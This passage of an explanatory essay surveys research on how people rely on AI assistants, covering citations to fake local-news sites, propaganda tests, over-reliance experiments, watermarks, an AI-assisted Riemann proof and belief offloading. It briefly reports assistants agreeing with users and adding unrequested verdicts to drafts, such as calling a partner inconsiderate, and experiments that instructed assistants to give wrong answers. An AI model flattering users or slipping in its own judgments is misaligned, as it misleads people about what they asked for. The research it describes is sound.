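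NPR, the American public broadcaster, found a similar pattern a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT cited a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat Sean McCann with the most detailed published plan and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo found that the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. Nine other sites each promoted one Democrat in the same way. McCann's party denied involvement, and NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

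A tester might pass this citation, since a site devoted to McCann presumably does describe his plan. But a site that covers only one candidate can't show that his plan is more detailed than his opponents'. Its stories could also all be true and still mislead, like the facts about the reservoir. Knowing who paid for the site would help a voter, but neither the link nor the page provides that information.

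Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher failure rate from a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. It found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so many must have failed for other reasons. Reviewers can disagree about bias and choice of sources more easily than about whether a page contains a claim, and a figure that combines those judgments with accuracy is hard to interpret.

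### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

Audits of assistants can make them look worse than they are if nobody tests the alternative in the same way. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with four search engines. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR put them to the chatbots and search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. The full counts appear in Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

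The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and all of them caught the false assumption about the monastery. They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 responses (7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links, though Google's mostly got the stories right. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

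The comparison slightly favours the chatbots, because a chatbot can challenge a story in its first sentence, while a searcher has to open and read the links to see it challenged. That is also an advantage for a user in a hurry. The gap between 7% and 15% is only suggestive, because it comes from just 30 stories.

These results are compatible with the poor results on election sites. The Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories were false claims about events that journalists had covered, so an assistant could often find a correction. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which models rejected 93% of the false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Few reporters cover a single House race in detail, so an assistant that searches for information about one has little to find besides a site full of favourable stories about one candidate. Those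 stories may contain nothing false for a fact-checker to correct.

Even in the NPR test, a correct-looking attribution could be false. Meta AI credited a claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video falsely presented as the magazine's. Anyone who trusted *Le Point* and didn't look for the article would have had what seemed like a good reason to believe propaganda.

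### What readers do with citations

Readers of AI overviews rarely check them against their sources, according to earlier research that Agnoli and colleagues cite. People who get news from chatbots may be more careful, since nearly half told the Reuters Institute that they often click through. In a randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and left people no more satisfied. The drop in clicks is understandable, because people ask for a summary partly to avoid reading the pages.

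A reader can learn something without opening every link. In the example with eight citations, two were bad. If Ana opened one at random, she would have a 25% chance of finding a bad one, and if she opened three, a 64% chance of finding at least one. A bad link would be a reason to check the claims that matter to her before acting on them, though it wouldn't show that its own claim was false. She could instead open the link beside the warning about the pill, since she plans to act on that claim.

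People who don't open links may still respond to the names beside them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people in the UK that the polling company Ipsos carried out for the Association of Online Publishers. More than 90% trusted an AI answer when it cited a source they trusted completely, compared with about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted and about 10% for one they completely distrusted. The association represents publishers, who want AI companies to value their names, and what people say they trust may differ from what they do when reading an answer.

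If readers do rely on a source's name, doing so is partly reasonable. A regulator's name beside a warning is better evidence than an unknown website's, if the regulator really issued the warning. But the name alone doesn't show whether the page supports the claim, and it may be misleading. "Kalamazoo Beacon" sounds like a local paper, and local papers usually have reporters and a reputation to protect. People who invent such names can gain some of the trust that real papers have earned.

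Citations have some value even to people who never open them. Because Google's overviews carry links, Xu and colleagues could check 98,020 claims. Ana can use their published result to decide how far to trust an overview. A company that expects outsiders to check its links also has more reason to get them right.

### Labels on files

The remaining kind of provenance concerns who or what made a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for *content credentials*. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record to each file of which device or program made it and how it was edited. It also signs the record with a cryptographic key, so anyone with the right software can detect later tampering. But a screenshot doesn't carry the record over, and some websites remove it when people upload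 a picture.

A *watermark* is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In a picture, it may be pixel changes too small to see. In text, the model can slightly favour certain words. Suppose that at each step a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups, and the model favours one group. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would belong to the favoured group. A watermarked text of that length might contain 130, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. If someone rewrote half the words, the count would fall to about 115. Ordinary writing reaches that count about once in 50 texts, so a detector that flagged such texts would accuse many people who had written their own work.

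Both kinds of label show where something came from, which is often a poor guide to whether it's true. A genuine photograph of an empty reservoir keeps valid credentials when someone posts it with a false caption. A computer-generated diagram of the liver may be accurate. A watermark in Ana's answer would show that a language model wrote it, which she already knew. Labels help more when the origin is in dispute, as when a video seems to show a politician taking a bribe. Even then, a missing label proves little, because not every program adds one and people can remove them.

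Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic imitation of real people or events, must disclose this, with lighter rules for art and satire. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, subject to agreement by the European Parliament and the member states. China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

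Article 50 does not require an assistant to cite its sources or ensure that they support its claims. It does require publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore print an AI-written article about St John's wort without a label once an editor had reviewed it. Ana might never learn that AI wrote the article, but she would know which newspaper to hold responsible if it was wrong.

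## Reliance and over-reliance

Few people open an assistant's links or ask it the same question from both sides. Mostly they read the answer and either accept or ignore it. How well this works depends on whether they accept true answers more often than false ones.

### What people feel and what they do

*Trust* is an attitude towards a source, while *reliance* is acting on its answers. A person who says she distrusts chatbots may still follow a chatbot's advice about a rash at night, when she has no one else to ask. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu et al., 2026) cites research in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task affected how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

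*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong answer, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a correct one. Researchers usually define *appropriate reliance* as accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant 100 questions about medicines, and it gets 80 of them right.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana follows the answer | 76 | 18 | 94 |
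| Ana rejects the answer | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Ana follows 95% of the assistant's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Her acceptance is therefore almost no evidence that an answer is true, with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 (95% divided by 90%). Of the answers she follows, 81% are right, compared with 80% if she had accepted everything. Her judgment improved accuracy by one percentage point, but for every 100 answers she received, she rejected four true ones. If she had the same habits and the assistant were right half the time, only 51% of what she accepted would be true.

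An overall success rate mostly reflects how good the assistant is, so researchers need to report separately how often people accept its right answers and how often they reject its wrong ones. Karnatak and colleagues point out that even then, someone may accept a right answer because she examined the evidence or because the screen's design encouraged her to defer. We can't tell which from a single answer. But a person who accepted nearly all the right answers and rejected nearly all the wrong ones, over hundreds of questions, would have to be responding to something that distinguishes them.

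### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people want to answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

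In the first of their three experiments, 238 people could consult an assistant on each of seven puzzles, and another 121 had no assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The ratio of the two is 1.16, only slightly better than Ana's.

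The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because some people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. If the wrong answers affected only the people who asked for them, those people's accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points.

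Having the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to be given more wrong answers weren't clearly less confident.

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with six hard questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose visual details that people seldom write about online, so the model they used was nearly always wrong. In their first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The effect was as large in a later experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as search summaries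 do.

In another of the experiments, people without AI were right 28% of the time and reported 30% confidence, so they were well calibrated. People with AI were right 10% of the time but reported 76% confidence.

These participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. If they expected the model to be right most of the time, it was reasonable to give its answer, and 76% may have been a fair estimate of its usual accuracy. But they almost stopped noticing which questions they couldn't answer, and noticing might have prompted them to look elsewhere.

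### Failing to benefit from right answers

People can also rely too little on a good assistant. Koch describes a 249-person study by He and colleagues in which participants who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI recommendations they should have accepted.

A larger experiment shows how much information can get lost between an assistant and its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK detailed descriptions of medical problems, such as a student's sudden and severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Each person had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some people had to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search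 or their own knowledge.

Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with people, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases. The people named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time. The people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

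The first loss happened partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in 7 of those. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

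The second loss happened when people chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. That share would have been much higher if people could recognise the good suggestions. Ana has the same weakness in the table, but here it led people to drop right answers as well as keep wrong ones.

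Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Better models may get more information from their users, but higher scores on medical tests don't guarantee it. In this experiment, the models' scores on exam questions and their results with simulated patients were both poor guides to how well real people did with them. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse.

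*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that an assistant should ask the key questions before it advises a patient, as doctors do. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one. Better questions should help the assistant get the information it needs, but they would do less to help users recognise the right suggestion.

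### Whether people learn whom to rely on

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to find out how good their assistant was. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to see whether people adjust when they can find out. Each person first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. The researchers chose which answer the adviser argued for in each conversation. In the first four conversations, the adviser's answer was always right, right half the time or never right. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the person's own answer. Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

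The table gives the percentage of people who ended the fifth conversation with the adviser's answer. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

| Adviser and final question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI; person was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI; person was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI; person was sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
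| 3. AI; person was sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. AI; person was sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human; person was sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people got feedback, they relied much more on an AI adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance).

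In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong. Among people who knew the adviser had been right every time before, 67% gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but never learned that it had been right. The 67% had started out with 95% confidence in their answers, on average. Knowing a source's record helps people choose between sources, but it also makes them more likely to believe a good source when it is wrong.

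People were sometimes more cautious in rating the adviser than in following it. In the first experiment, those with the adviser that was never right rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just taken its advice on the fifth question. They gave the rating after learning whether the fifth answer was correct, which may have lowered it. They also felt least sure about the fifth question, so many had little other basis for an answer. But someone who had fully taken account of four wrong answers out of four would have leaned towards the opposite answer.

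The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all five conversations, people finished with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% and the humans 50%, so reliance on AI began high and mostly fell when people saw it fail. A good record helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers may have undermined their record by explaining even correct answers badly. These advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, so we can infer little from the comparison about how Ana would choose between an assistant and a pharmacist.

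Being right helped AI advisers change people's minds mainly when those people were confident in their own answers. When a person was 50% confident, an AI adviser was about 1 percentage point more likely to change her mind if it was right than if it was wrong. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who had the right answer were harder to persuade when they were more confident. But confidence was a poor safeguard overall, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Being right was a clearer advantage for human advisers, who succeeded in the final conversation 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. They did worst when they had to argue against an answer that they and the other person had both got right.

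The advisers were following instructions to persuade, and most participants were students with no money at stake. Ordinary assistants make unintentional mistakes and often agree with the user, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to them. The difference that feedback made is more useful, because the researchers found it again when they assigned feedback at random.

### Why feedback is often missing

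People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing mistakes. Jones and colleagues add that feedback on advice about money, diet or a career may take years to arrive. It can also be hard to interpret. For example, someone who follows advice on a job application and gets rejected can't tell whether the advice was to blame. Many questions about history, politics or relationships never get a settled answer.

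How a person acts on an answer can also determine whether she ever finds out if it was correct. If the assistant wrongly tells Ana that a herb weakens her contraceptive pill, she avoids the herb and never discovers the mistake. If it wrongly tells her that a herb is harmless, she might become pregnant months later, but she couldn't tell whether the herb was the cause, because pills occasionally fail without one. After years of asking such questions, she could have a strong impression that the assistant is reliable, with almost no evidence for it.

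### Remedies that help people discriminate

The easiest way to reduce over-reliance is to make people accept fewer answers of every kind. Suppose a stern warning halves the number of right and wrong answers Ana follows, to 38 right and 9 wrong. Her over-reliance has fallen from 90% to 45%, but still only 81% of the answers she accepts are right, and she no longer follows 38 right answers that she used to follow. A remedy that helped her tell right answers from wrong ones might instead leave her following 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so that 92% of the answers she accepted were right.

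General warnings seem to work mainly in the first way. In an experiment with 500 people, Zhou and colleagues compared the usual short disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information, especially when they dealt with health risks. But they didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI became more confident about this, while people who disliked analytical thinking became less so. The experiment measured trust and confidence, not whether people followed right or wrong advice, so it can't show how much true advice the warnings would have led people to reject.

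*Worded uncertainty*, such as "I'm not sure, but", can work better than the stern warning if it appears mostly when the model's confidence is low, as Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis suggested. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which communicating uncertainty reduced over-reliance. An assistant that sounded unsure about everything would have the same effect as the warning.

Visible inconsistencies can be informative for a similar reason, so an assistant could answer twice and show the user when the answers disagree. Going by GPT-5's double-checking results on hard factual questions, someone who followed only the consistent answers would keep about 86% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones, which separates right from wrong far better than people did in Shaw and Nave's experiment. This calculation assumes that people would follow the rule, and answering twice wouldn't help with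 mistakes that a model repeats every time. But it might have helped the person whom the model told to lie down in a dark room, if the second answer had been to seek emergency care.

Sources let a user tell true answers from false ones if she reads them, or if true answers come with better sources than false answers do. Giving a model web search isn't enough. Command R+ was the only one of Bean and colleagues' three models that searched the internet, and people using it did no better than people using the other two. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a button that checked answers against evidence lowered trust, but every answer was false, so the experiment didn't test whether people would still accept a true answer after checking it.

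Designers can also discourage people from quickly accepting an AI's answer by making them wait for it or give their own first. According to Zhou and colleagues, these interventions, called *cognitive forcing functions*, can reduce over-reliance, but the effect varies with the task and the person.

Giving people more time may do little by itself to reduce over-reliance. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who had 30 seconds for each puzzle followed 72.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, and people who had unlimited time followed 74.6%. A compulsory delay might work differently, because the people with unlimited time could still answer at once.

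Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer gives a person something to compare it with. Koch recommends doing this for that reason, but did not directly test its effect on reliance. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered first, and many still gave up correct answers they had been sure of. Answering first may still have helped somewhat, since the experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice before answering. One of Bean and colleagues' participants went further and seems to have deliberately withheld a piece of information from the model, then used it to test the conditions the model suggested.

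Two studies gave people a financial incentive to be careful, but the effect is hard to interpret in one of them. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people asked the AI about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, using it less would have raised accuracy even if people were no better at telling good advice from bad.

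Shaw and Nave's third experiment can distinguish selectivity from general suspicion, because the assistant was right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they became more selective instead of just more suspicious, although they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement, and users outside a laboratory often lack it.

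### When more reliance is reasonable

Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones should still follow an assistant that is right more often than she is. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be rational for this reason, and their data support this. People in the first experiment solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone, 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the last two rates held, an assistant would help on average whenever it was right more than 36% of the time. The assistant in the experiment was right about half the time, and people using it solved roughly 51%, so they did slightly better than alone even with this much uncritical acceptance. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved about 69%. As assistants improve, people who refuse to rely on them will make more avoidable mistakes.

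The main reply is that rare errors are harder to notice. Suppose Ana checks every answer, and each check takes two minutes. When the assistant is right 80% of the time, she finds a mistake every ten minutes on average. When it is right 99% of the time, she finds one every three hours and twenty minutes, and she will probably have stopped checking before then. Automation researchers call this lapse *complacency*. The experiments described here can't measure it well, because their assistants were wrong so often. The closest evidence is from Jones and colleagues, whose adviser was most persuasive after a run of correct answers.

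A more accurate assistant can still leave Ana better off, even if it makes her complacent. In the first table she accepted 18 wrong answers out of 100. If the assistant were right 99% of the time and she accepted everything, she would accept only one. Complacency matters more when that one error would do serious harm, or when the errors are concentrated in unusual questions, such as rare conditions, where her experience with everyday questions is a poor guide.

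She therefore needs to check some answers more than others, even if she thinks they are equally likely to be right. Suppose she thinks any answer about herbs and her pill has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the assistant wrongly says a herb weakens the pill, she would needlessly give up a remedy for low mood that she could replace with another. If it wrongly says the herb is harmless, she could have an unwanted pregnancy. A five-minute call to a pharmacist who would catch the error is worth making if avoiding that error matters more to her than 500 minutes of her time.

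## Understanding and making up one's own mind

Suppose Ana rings the pharmacist, who confirms that St John's wort weakens the pill. On almost any account of knowledge, she now knows that it does. She may still not understand why, and she has taken the conclusion from others instead of reaching it herself. That hardly matters for a decision about a herb, but it matters more for students, researchers and voters, who often need to understand an answer or work it out for themselves.

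### Knowing that and understanding why

To understand why something is true, a person has to grasp what makes it true well enough to work out what would happen in different circumstances. Ana can know that the herb weakens her pill just by remembering a reliable warning. If she also grasps that the herb makes the liver break down the pill's hormones faster, she can work out that a copper coil, which contains no hormones, wouldn't have this problem. She can also see why she should ask about any other medicine that the liver breaks down in the same way.

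Ana could repeat the assistant's point about the liver to a friend without understanding it. A better test of her understanding is to ask her about the coil, which the answer didn't mention.

### A proof that nobody has fully explained

Mathematicians recently came to know that the Riemann hypothesis, a very important claim about prime numbers, is true without understanding why. Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no factors except 1 and themselves. Nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that, according to the hypothesis, the actual distribution never strays too far from this pattern.

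On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One person reading a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to read it.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how other mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Different people had written some of these checkers in different programming languages, so their agreement is much better evidence than agreement between two assistants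 trained on the same text.

Explaining the proof is taking longer. A few days after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality about powers of primes, but the inequality rests on thirteen further statements that the guide doesn't prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that doesn't derive one arithmetic bound it uses. These gaps are only in the explanations,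 since the computer has checked every step of the Lean proof.

So far, everyone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis seems to be roughly like the person in Hila's example who takes mathematicians' word for a theorem, except that they also rely on software.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this leaves out what makes proofs valuable. A mathematician can in principle go through a traditional proof herself, so it gives her reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. She can also share its ideas and use them elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust each other in practice. But they argue that a proof nobody can grasp doesn't do what proofs have traditionally done.

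They are right that something is missing, but "empty" is too strong. According to Yates, mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". All of those results now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands the new proof. A known truth can serve as a premise even when nobody can explain it. But without an explanation, mathematicians have little idea which parts of the argument would work on other problems.

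Terence Tao, another mathematician, has suggested that his field should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls *proof digestion*. This includes explaining a result, refereeing it and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett). Sernau's shorter version appeared five days after the original, so AI may speed up digestion as well as discovery.

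### A conference that asks for explanations

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science (the mathematical study of what computers can do), has already changed its rules because authors may not understand their own results. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 meeting writes that AI has made it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors probably couldn't explain their result or say what to study next.

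Every submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main ideas and the hardest parts of the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to appear on screen and give the talk. The committee also allows AI in research and reviewing, and expects people to disclose how they used it. The rule thus allows a proof from any source, as long as at least one human author can explain it.

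The committee has practical reasons for this. Researchers come to STOC partly to learn from each other, and they learn little from a speaker who can't answer basic questions. The organisers also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and they limited each author to five.

A video tests understanding better than a paper does, since an assistant can write the whole paper. But an author could still memorize a script an assistant wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask what would happen if one assumption were dropped. A short live interview would be harder to fake, though it would take far more of the reviewers' time. The committee calls its policies experiments and seems undecided about how much the video should count. The policy document describes the paper as the main thing being evaluated, but the instructions let reviewers reject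 a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

### Whether people learn from conversations

Most people will never have to explain an assistant's answer on video, so they may not find out how much they have learned. Their own impressions are an uncertain guide. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people used a chatbot designed to help voters compare political parties. They generally agreed that they understood the political landscape better as a result (a median rating of 5 out of 7), and they appreciated that the chatbot made complicated terms easier to follow.

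People who already liked AI reported learning more, and the odds of reporting a larger gain were 2.4 times as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used one. Frequent users may actually learn more because they ask better questions. But people who like chatbots may also rate any conversation with one more generously, and ratings alone can't separate the two explanations.

A better study would measure knowledge and confidence separately, because a conversation can raise one without the other. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) does this for political conversations with a language model. It concludes that people's engagement and political efficacy (roughly, their confidence that they can understand and take part in politics) matter more for learning than the model's explanations do. This fits the experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident without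 helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the result is an association, and engaged people may learn more from any source, so it doesn't show that an assistant could teach bored users more by getting them to type more.

After closing the conversation, Ana could test her learning the way STOC tests its authors, by explaining the answer to someone who asks questions. If she gets stuck on the copper coil, she'll know she doesn't understand that part.

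### Belief offloading

Someone who lets an assistant explain things to her may also let it decide what she thinks. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines *belief offloading* as using an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief. It is a kind of *cognitive offloading*, which means using one's surroundings to save mental effort, as when someone saves passwords on a computer instead of memorising them. Unlike a password, a belief guides what a person does and what else she concludes, and other people can hold her responsible for it.

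Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for belief offloading, and Ana's original exchange with the assistant can meet all of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | The assistant's output helps cause the belief | She believes the herb weakens the pill because the assistant said so |
| Formation | The person reasons from the belief or acts on it | She leaves the jar on the shelf |
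| Integration | The belief lasts and guides her in other situations | A year later, she warns her sister about the herb |

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an assistant where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a rather upmarket chain. He starts shopping there regularly and gradually comes to see himself as the sort of person who does, though his own values might have led him to ALDI, which is cheaper. In a second version, he asks for good prices and quality. The assistant tells him that Waitrose is closer but more expensive, and he chooses ALDI. Guingrich and colleagues count this version as mere cognitive offloading, because the assistant collected the information and he made the decision.

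Guingrich and colleagues aren't consistent about whether belief offloading requires integration. Their definition demands all three conditions, but they later write that uptake and formation may already be enough, and that integration makes the offloading stable. If integration isn't required, Ana offloads a belief every time she asks an assistant for a train's platform and walks to it. Requiring it limits the term to beliefs that stay with her, which are the ones they mostly worry about.

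### How this differs from trusting a doctor

If Ana had asked her doctor instead, she would have believed the warning because the doctor gave it, left the jar on the shelf, and warned her sister a year later. All three conditions would still hold, so they don't distinguish belief offloading from ordinary trust in an expert.

Guingrich and colleagues propose a different distinction. They argue that a human witness passes on a belief that somebody already holds, while an AI system generates or frames a claim in a way that the user would not have come up with alone. But this misclassifies some cases. An assistant that restates the warning in the official leaflet passes on what the regulator already believes. A doctor who looks at Ana's other medicines and medical history may reach a new conclusion that Ana could never have reached herself. By this test, the doctor looks more like the AI system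 than the assistant does.

The conditions also don't depend on how good the belief is, so they hold equally whether the assistant read the leaflet or guessed. Belief offloading therefore describes how someone came to hold a belief. It isn't a fault in itself, since people can safely learn their date of birth from a parent.

The paper draws a more useful distinction between offloading and *belief delegation*, in which a person hands over the research but keeps the final say, as when she asks for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then decides. Whether delegation is better than offloading depends on the question. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of yes-or-no questions about herbs correctly, and Ana's own hunches are right 60% of the time. If she went with her hunch whenever the two disagreed, she would be right 60% of the time, the same as without the assistant.

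Ana's own judgment matters more when the answer depends on what she values. In the vote on closing the town centre to cars, she may reasonably take someone else's word for how much traffic would fall, but no one else can tell her how much to care about quiet streets compared with easy parking. If she asks the assistant how to vote, it has to weigh the two for her, and she may not notice.

People can also pick up beliefs they never asked for. Guingrich and colleagues describe someone who wants help wording a message to a partner about the partner's behaviour. The assistant supplies the wording but adds that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument because of that remark, and the belief that the partner doesn't respect them then affects later decisions. Ana knew she was relying on the assistant's verdict about the herb and could have checked it with a pharmacist, but this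 user asked for a draft and may not realise that the assistant also gave a verdict they could check.

Requests for practical help are common even in politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines real conversations about subjects such as taxes, courts, war and public services. Seeking information, writing and working with documents account for 89.5% of the users' political messages. People seem to use assistants for these tasks much more than for advice on what to think. But the categories describe what users wanted done, so they don't show whether the help changed what users believed. If Ana asks for a letter to the council opposing the closure, the assistant will supply reasons as well as wording, and she may still believe those reasons long after she has sent the letter.

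Suppose the regulator withdraws its warning about the herb. If Ana remembers that her belief came from an assistant's summary of that warning, she knows to drop it. If she thinks she worked it out for herself, she has no particular reason to reconsider. Guingrich and colleagues note that a person can feel she reached a belief independently even though an AI system's output caused it. People also forget when a belief came from a doctor or a book, but an assistant may make this more common because the user's own words are mixed in with its conclusions.

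### The feeling of knowing

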